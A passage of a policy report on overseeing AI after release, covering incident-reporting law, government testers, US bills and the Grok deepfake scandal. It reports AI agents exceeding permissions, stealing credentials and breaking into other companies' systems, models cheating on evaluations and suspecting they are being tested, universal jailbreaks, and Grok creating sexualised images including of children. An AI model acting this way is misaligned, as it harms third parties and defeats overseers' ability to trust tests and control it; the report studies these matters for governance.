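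A report under the Code would not have gone to Services Australia. Reports go to regulators, and none of the four laws lists the owner of the affected server as a recipient. The owner is often the only party that can fix the vulnerability, but it will be notified only if the company does so voluntarily, as OpenAI eventually did in Australia.

A duty to report only incidents that cause harm can leave regulators unaware of earlier failures. OpenAI's staff had already caught agents exceeding their permissions in late May and on 27 June. Neither episode injured anyone or caused significant damage that was known at the time, so the rule might not have required a report. A regulator that had heard about them could have asked what OpenAI was changing before it resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

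Arnold and Llerena describe a related circularity in the state laws. A company often cannot tell without an investigation whether an incident involved deception or indicates greater danger to the public. The laws make those findings a condition of reporting, although reports are meant to help produce them.

### Reasons to keep the duty narrow

There are good reasons not to make every oddity reportable. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million contained something reportable, a review of that size would produce thousands of reports. The AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, and they could easily miss the one report that described a real break-in.

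Vague wording makes this worse. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the EU's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are undefined or loosely described. A company that risks a fine for not reporting an incident may well report anything that might count as one.

The burden of reporting is a weaker argument against the present state laws. Arnold and Llerena point out that these reports require little more than a date and a brief summary. It is hard to see why such short reports should be required only after an injury.

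A more serious concern is that companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, and then faced a prime minister's rebuke and an inquiry into possible criminal charges. A competitor that never checked its old runs would have had nothing to report. Broader reporting triggers would strengthen this incentive unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents and keep usable records.

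Companies also need to be able to study failures without treating each one as a legal event. OpenAI said it had handled the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and the Hugging Face one as a security incident. This distinction is reasonable when a model misbehaves inside the company's own test environment, but it is less convincing for the wiki, which belonged to someone else.

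On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to ABC News, the framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. These triggers are wider than those in the state laws, and none requires an injury. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and the public first heard about the Medicare breach from Albanese, eight days after the framework was published.

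### What 480 earlier incidents left on the record

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring and reporting are visible when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from published reports. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, misinformation, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480.

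The researchers then compared each incident with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US risk management framework. An automated analysis searched the reports for keywords, such as those for monitoring, recalls or notifications, and combined the results with database fields, such as who had detected the problem. It rated each applicable provision as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

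In 77.1 percent of the incidents, the analysis found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 requires. It also found no evidence of a serious-incident report in 82.9 percent of the cases where the researchers thought Article 73 applied. Companies or authorities recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 percent of incidents, though usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

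These figures are weak evidence of whether companies will obey the EU's reporting rules. The high-risk duties had not started, and the sample included incidents from outside the EU. Article 73 reports also go to authorities rather than the public, so a news article could easily omit one.

Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5 percent counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 percent of the incidents that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that the group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. But they also used the detection method as one of their two indicators of compliance with Article 72. An incident that a company detected itself was therefore likely to score well because of how compliance was measured, so the gap cannot show that monitoring improves compliance.

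The finding that outsiders detected 95 percent of the incidents is more informative. The figure is surely too high for all AI failures, because faults that companies catch and fix quietly rarely end up in a public database. Still, journalists, users and researchers clearly find many of the failures that companies don't announce, as Von Arx and Byrd did with the wiki. Mumtaz and colleagues want the rules to give independent auditors, civil society groups and affected communities an explicit role. They also propose a single form of incident reporting across jurisdictions, which would reduce costs for companies that answer to several regulators.

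### Proposals for a better reporting system

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The paper notes that proposals for reporting systems differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two purposes for reporting: to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, and to make providers accountable. Early warning needs many reports, including reports of near misses, and companies will send more of them if they don't expect punishment. But accountability requires a named company and a possible penalty, so a single form sent to one regulator will probably serve one purpose better than the other.

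Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much a report could teach the government and the public. Companies would report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but incidents involving neither could also require one. The duty would cover models that companies use only internally, and an agency could adjust the list as some kinds of incident become familiar.

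That standard would cover the wiki and the Hugging Face breach, but it relies heavily on the company's judgement of what counts as unexpected. A second, simpler criterion could be whether an agent entered or altered someone else's system without authorisation. This would cover both incidents and the Medicare breach, but exclude the many cases in which a model cheats on a test within its own environment.

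To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and fast reports for a few severe ones. If a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, a company could send a simple notice first, much as Article 73 allows. Companies could also anonymise and combine some reports. Arnold and Llerena would also have the law set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not escape a duty by doing a careless one.

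Arnold and Llerena want incident reports to state how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the developer alerted the people affected. Authorities would have powers to investigate when a report was incomplete. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, made a similar demand about OpenAI's wiki report, saying that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take.

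Arnold and Llerena also want governments to warn vulnerable companies and each other. Some US state laws restrict this, so a state agency with little authority could end up holding information that national security officials need. In the EU, Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements. The AI Office could use such an agreement to warn a government like Australia's about a break-in if the developer had noticed and reported it to the EU.

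## Government testers: the AI safety institute network and proposals for standing access

METR investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission, and most government testers also need a developer's permission to test its models. Since 2023, a number of countries have set up public institutes, usually called AI safety institutes, to study advanced AI models. Their staff sometimes test a model before its release, which a market regulator rarely gets to do. The institutes mainly produce knowledge about how to test.

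### A network for comparing tests

Ten of these bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network described its members as "technical organisations" and itself as a "forum" in its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

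The members chose four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Their statement qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could keep its test results to itself without breaking a commitment. The statement gives the network no power to inspect a company, obtain a model or order a change. The European Commission has such powers through the AI Office, but they come from EU law, and joining the network did not extend them to anyone else.

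The network's limited role has some advantages. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a server, and a developer may show more to a scientist than to an official who can fine it. But if members find a dangerous model, the network itself can do little except tell people.

The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore led one strand, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. Four Australian organisations, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute, contributed to both. Singapore and the UK published the findings for a machine learning conference in Vancouver in July 2025. The aim was to improve methods for testing agents and work towards common practice,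 so the findings contributed to research but did not determine whether any product was safe to sell.

The members had picked the right dangers, since a year later OpenAI's agents stole credentials and broke into another company's systems. But the network's later documents show that the exercise left much unsettled about how to test for such behaviour.

In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The name describes the work more accurately and also drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names.

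The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Most are sound laboratory practice. Testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, give uncertainty estimates, and check how a system performs in different languages. None of the points covers monitoring a system after release.

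One of the five open questions in the same document is how to test AI systems as opposed to models. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the instructions, tools, permissions and software around it, through which an agent causes harm. The members agreed on the need to evaluate whole systems but had not settled on a good way to do it.

The institutes completed their first guidance document in Seoul in July 2026. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs of the tests. Singapore's institute also published a paper on testing systems, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The Singapore paper recommends realistic test environments and measuring both an agent's result and how it got there.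 The method matters because an agent that cheats to get the right answer would pass a test that checks only answers.

Canada's paper argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon or get around safeguards. France's paper advises testers with limited time to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. This is good advice, but awkward for institutes that cannot make the decision themselves. The network's members plan to cover agents next.

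### What three testers may do

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is among the most experienced of these bodies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It has no statutory right of access to a company's models and cannot order a company to withdraw one.

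The institute's influence comes from finding faults that companies then want to fix. One example is the universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours would deter a casual criminal but would do little to stop a determined one.

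The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Roll Call reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

The US government can also apply pressure through export controls. Mills reports that in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the safeguards. This was the first time the US had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. An export licence governs who may receive a model abroad, so it is poorly suited to dealing with misbehaviour at home. But a company that knows the department can restrict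 its foreign business has a good reason to accept a nominally voluntary review.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement; its legal reach over unreleased models is disputed |
| Test after release | As an ordinary customer, or more deeply by agreement | As an ordinary customer, or more deeply by agreement | By legal right, under certain conditions |
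| Demand access | No | No | Yes, and a company that refuses risks a fine |
| Stop a system | No | No, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can decide which version the testers receive, how long they can test it, and whether to continue the arrangement after an unwelcome result. Testers who want to keep their access therefore have some reason to soften their criticism. In a letter to the US Senate, published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

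Legal rights also have a weakness, because officials may not use them. By late November the AI Office had the strongest powers of the three but had publicly used only its power to ask questions, while the UK institute had been testing unreleased models for years without any powers. The best arrangement for a tester is probably a cooperative relationship with a legal right to fall back on. METR says on its home page that it gives the AI Office technical assistance and works with the UK institute, so some of the same expertise is already available under both arrangements.

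### When a model suspects a test

A test before release is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to do something forbidden.

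The number leaves little evidence about how the model acts when it does not consider that it might be being tested. It does not show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. A shop assistant may wonder whether a customer is a company inspector and still serve that customer as usual.

Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and the model behaves well in all of them. They can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such cases. Now suppose that in 960 of them the model considered that it might be in a test. If suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 40 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean results are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7 percent. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, the upper bound on bad actions rises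 from about 3,000 a day to about 70,000.

Even those 40 cases could be misleading. The tasks may be unusually simple, which would explain why the model did not suspect a test, and a model can presumably suspect one without writing it down.

Testers would benefit from knowing how often the model also treats work for real customers as a possible test. If it nearly always does, its good behaviour in tests may carry over into use, since it would rarely act as if unobserved. The dangerous case is a model that can tell tests from real use. To find out which case applies, testers would have to compare test results with records of the model in use, so better testing before one release depends partly on access after an earlier release.

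According to a November 2026 Help Net Security article, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Tests of ability are less affected by whether a model thinks it is being tested. If a model writes a working attack on a server, it can do so regardless of what it believed. A poor result is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have held back, so the network's guidance discusses how to draw out a model's best performance.

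The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the report it introduces, draws on interviews with 25 experts to study how all three could get harder. A model that can tell it is being tested mainly makes audits less reliable. If models also stop writing out their reasoning in a readable form, monitors and investigators also lose their best evidence.

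*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from legal scholarship, arguing that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or whom it affects, and that governance needs continuous evaluation grounded in law.

### Why a test before release still matters

The release decision remains just as important. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the last chance to block all use of it is before release. The developer's monitoring will not cover what people do with copies on their own machines.

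Some harms also happen too fast for a monitor to stop. If a model gives someone a usable method for making a pathogen, closing that person's account an hour later does not take the method back. OpenAI now aims for a pause within about an hour, but even that would be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a hospital's backups in five minutes. In such cases the developer has to withhold the ability or block the action beforehand.

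The jailbreak work shows that when testers find a way round a safeguard before release, the developer can repair it before any criminal has access to the model. After release, criminals may find and use the same weakness before the developer repairs it.

The argument for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models and for abilities that could cause mass casualties. It is weaker for ordinary agent failures, which depend on the tools, permissions and instructions a customer adds later. Tests before release cannot cover all of those combinations, and the developer can usually still switch off a model it hosts.

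Control before release also needs a test whose result people can rely on. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in a blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The institute said the blueprint reads as a list of obligations but is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. The network's guidance, completed a month later, supplies some of the missing methods but offers little yet for agents.

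The coalition letter to the Senate asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which is better than waiting for the public release. Even that might be too late if a model first does something dangerous during the examination itself, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, was the most detailed outside look at a developer's internal work that year. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

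That estimate describes a process inside the company, so no test of a finished model could have produced it. It helps regulators judge how quickly an assessment goes out of date. If models improve twice as fast, a yearly audit has to cover about twice as much change.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. It also gave METR the full report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) used it to comment on what the company planned to leave out of the public version. Readers of that public version therefore know that an independent reviewer has seen the redacted material.

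The next review was more critical. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff on how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of problems such as its sample size and the framing of its questions.

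That report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on material that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence in other collaborations, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. Summarising evidence can hide as much as redacting it, and outsiders find the omissions harder to notice.

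By November METR had also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Five days after the independent assessment appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR can't be said to have forced the announcement, but repeated access had let an outsider compare one company report with the next and correct it, which is hard to do in a single visit.

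The public could not check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, since other developers could follow a description of what makes AI research faster. The redactions also benefit Anthropic, because the same details are commercially valuable. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR, which accepts model access and usage credits from the companies it studies.

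One of the better arguments for official access is that a government evaluator bound by secrecy could see the unredacted evidence and act on it without publishing it. METR, by contrast, cannot require Anthropic to do anything, and it acknowledged at the time of the 2025 pilot that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

METR's assessment still covered a period that had ended. Its red-teaming of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents comes closer to runtime oversight. The red team plays the attacker to test the monitoring system rather than the model, and the results remain useful for as long as the company keeps using that system.

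### Auditors by 31 December

US policy currently relies on promises from AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulatory and focused on internal controls and independent audits.

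The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with a White House task force. By 31 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

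The internal teams may prove more useful than the auditors. They will be close enough to observe the running system, and a company without such a team has nobody to respond to an alarm. The auditor will work for the company it audits, under a contract the company has negotiated. Financial auditors do too, but the law specifies what they must check and penalizes them for some failures.

### Three bills and an emergency order

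Congress has several stronger proposals, but none is law. Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier models as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a House draft in June included a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

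The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* is the oldest of the three. In the original text by Representative Jay Obernolte, its stated purpose is to oversee both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. It combined transparency reports, audits, incident reports and an emergency power for the government, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Larger developers would have more duties. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have to file transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety framework and an independent audit every year.

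Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but that check does not make a weak framework stronger.

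Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Despite its name, the bill is mainly a licensing scheme. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the verification. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but that is compatible with their view if companies treat a voluntary review as something they had better pass. A statute would at least give companies a published standard and a decision they could challenge.

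In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and that the law should require every company to have them. A House bill goes furthest in this direction.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Because Maloy is a Republican, the draft is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging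 Face a clearer claim against OpenAI.

Under the draft, CAISI could also require a company to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power would turn CAISI from a voluntary tester into a regulator, and companies might become somewhat less candid with it.

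*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not start until September 2028. Until they did, the secretary could order a halt but would have no evaluators to advise on when one was needed.

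A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu has the same weakness. It would require companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the proposal two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give the department power over a running system, but that power would have been useless during the attack because nobody who could have alerted the department knew whose agents were responsible.

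### Amodei's plan and the objections to it

In June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

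The three-month waiting period is the most original part. It applies to internal use, which rules about public release don't cover, and it would give somebody time to watch a new model do limited work before it gained influence over its successor. Waiting alone would only delay the model's start on the same job, but evaluators who study records of its work during those months may learn things that no test has revealed.

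David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to a December Axios article, *AI leaders beg*. The term refers to an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that would put a small competitor out of business. A threshold based on computing power or spending would address much of this concern by exempting companies that are not training frontier models. The power to block training also weakens the charge, because it would affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic.

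People who want strict rules have a different complaint, about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei's November plan is much stronger than the October draft, and it will be easier to judge which one the company wants when it supports a particular text.

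Another objection is that short delays achieve little. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate concerns one company's delay and does not show what a legal requirement on every frontier developer would do. But it suggests that the case for a waiting period should rest more on what evaluators could learn from it than on the delay to dangerous capabilities.

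### Which proposals would reach a running system

The proposals differ in how much they would let an outsider see of a model at work:

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | View of a running system | Government's power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | Mostly the company's own team | None under the accord |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Limited, since an audit is periodic | Can block a dangerous model |
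| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Little, since the main check comes before release | Can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Possible during development and internal use | Can block a release or issue an emergency order |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Possible during development and internal use | Can block risky training |

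The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is a hard case for all of these proposals. OpenAI never meant to release it, so the MONITOR Act would not have required approval. A yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act might have found that OpenAI did not monitor its evaluations, if the auditor had looked at them before July. That finding would have been valuable, but nobody would have been monitoring the model on the weekend of the attack.

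Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had the best chance. They might have asked why the company monitored its coding agents more closely than its cybersecurity tests, and they could have seen the alert of 27 June. To do this, besides working on site, they would need to receive the same alerts as the company's security staff, at the same time, and be able to read the agents' records without requesting each file.

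Government testers would also need authority to pause a run themselves. OpenAI decided to carry on after the June alert, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face. An evaluator who disagreed with that decision would have had to persuade the Commerce Secretary that a test with no known victim yet was a serious and immediate danger.

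## Grok's sexualised images: regulators act on a product already in public use

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered image. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others for blood and bruises. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

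Anyone could observe Grok on X, unlike the model that broke into Hugging Face, which only OpenAI could observe. Regulators still took between one and seven weeks to act formally after the story broke.

### Restrictions and official action, week by week

Isolated cases surfaced in May 2025. The European Commission asked X about Grok in September, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The December trend became international news in the first days of January.

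| Date in 2026 | The company | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Musk jokes about a Grok image of a toaster in a bikini | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | Grok's account on X limits image replies to paying subscribers | The UK prime minister asks for "all options", including a ban on X; Japan formally asks for improvements |
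| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | xAI announces that X users can no longer put real people in revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 16 January | | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a case |
| 3 February | | The UK's data protection regulator opens investigations; French authorities search X's Paris offices |
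| 17 February | | Ireland's data protection regulator announces an inquiry |
| 19 March | Image generation on Grok's own website and app becomes subscriber-only | |

Users could get around each restriction. After 9 January, people who didn't pay could still use X's "Edit image" feature or Grok's website and app. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that the 14 January change applied only where such images are illegal. Users of the separate Grok app could still make them afterwards.

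### How many images

Computer Weekly describes a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Fifty-three percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people presented as women. In an analysis of 20,000 Grok images from the same week, 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These categories describe clothing and apparent age but don't establish who had consented, so the 53 percent is not a rate of abuse.

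Another analysis covered 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. That rate would produce about 160,000 images in a day. Reuters counted requests, and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis within ten minutes on 2 January, or roughly 600 an hour. The two counts used different definitions on different days, so the tenfold gap between them gives little reason to doubt either.

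*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Counts of public posts also leave out what people made privately on Grok's own website and app. *Wired* reported far more graphic material there than in the public posts. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items and judged that almost 10 percent showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activities.

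### Blocking orders

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok 8 to 14 days after 2 January. Indonesia's communications minister ordered the block there, calling sexualised deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia's communications regulator ordered the block in that country, and the Philippines relied on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

A national block is quick because the authority doesn't first have to establish which of the company's safeguards failed. But it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for something harmless, and it does little to protect a woman in Jakarta from a user in another country who uploads her photograph.

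Blocking Grok was probably useful as a bargaining tool. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access after 12 days, once X had announced further safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

In the UK, a ban on X was more a political threat than an immediate option. Ofcom has to ask a court to block a site, and in its February update on the case, Ofcom (2026) said that the legal bar was high and that it was unlikely to make such applications routinely. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused the country of wanting to suppress free speech.

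### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

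The Act deals mainly with sharing images, but the problem with Grok began when it created them. Ofcom explained that an image a chatbot creates without searching the internet generally falls under the Act only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The investigation did not cover users who moved from X to the app to create the same images.

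Criminal law covered some of this gap. On 6 February it became an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. The offence is aimed at the person typing the request, and the police would have to identify them.

Ofcom looked at the product in operation through a "behavioural audit" in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its researchers planned to use their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X. This is close to runtime oversight, and it needed no special access from the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the official page for the case, gives no results from the audit.

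The same page describes one definite change to X. Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proof that their users were adults, a fault not directly connected with the reports about Grok. X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after opening the investigation, it had not issued even a provisional decision, though it planned another update before the end of the year.

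### The European Commission and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission announced its case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) on 26 January, 24 days after the French referral. One duty at issue is to send the Commission a risk assessment before adding a feature with a critical impact on the platform's risks. So although the product is already in public use, the case depends partly on a risk assessment that X may have been required to submit before launch.

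Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X was obliged to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

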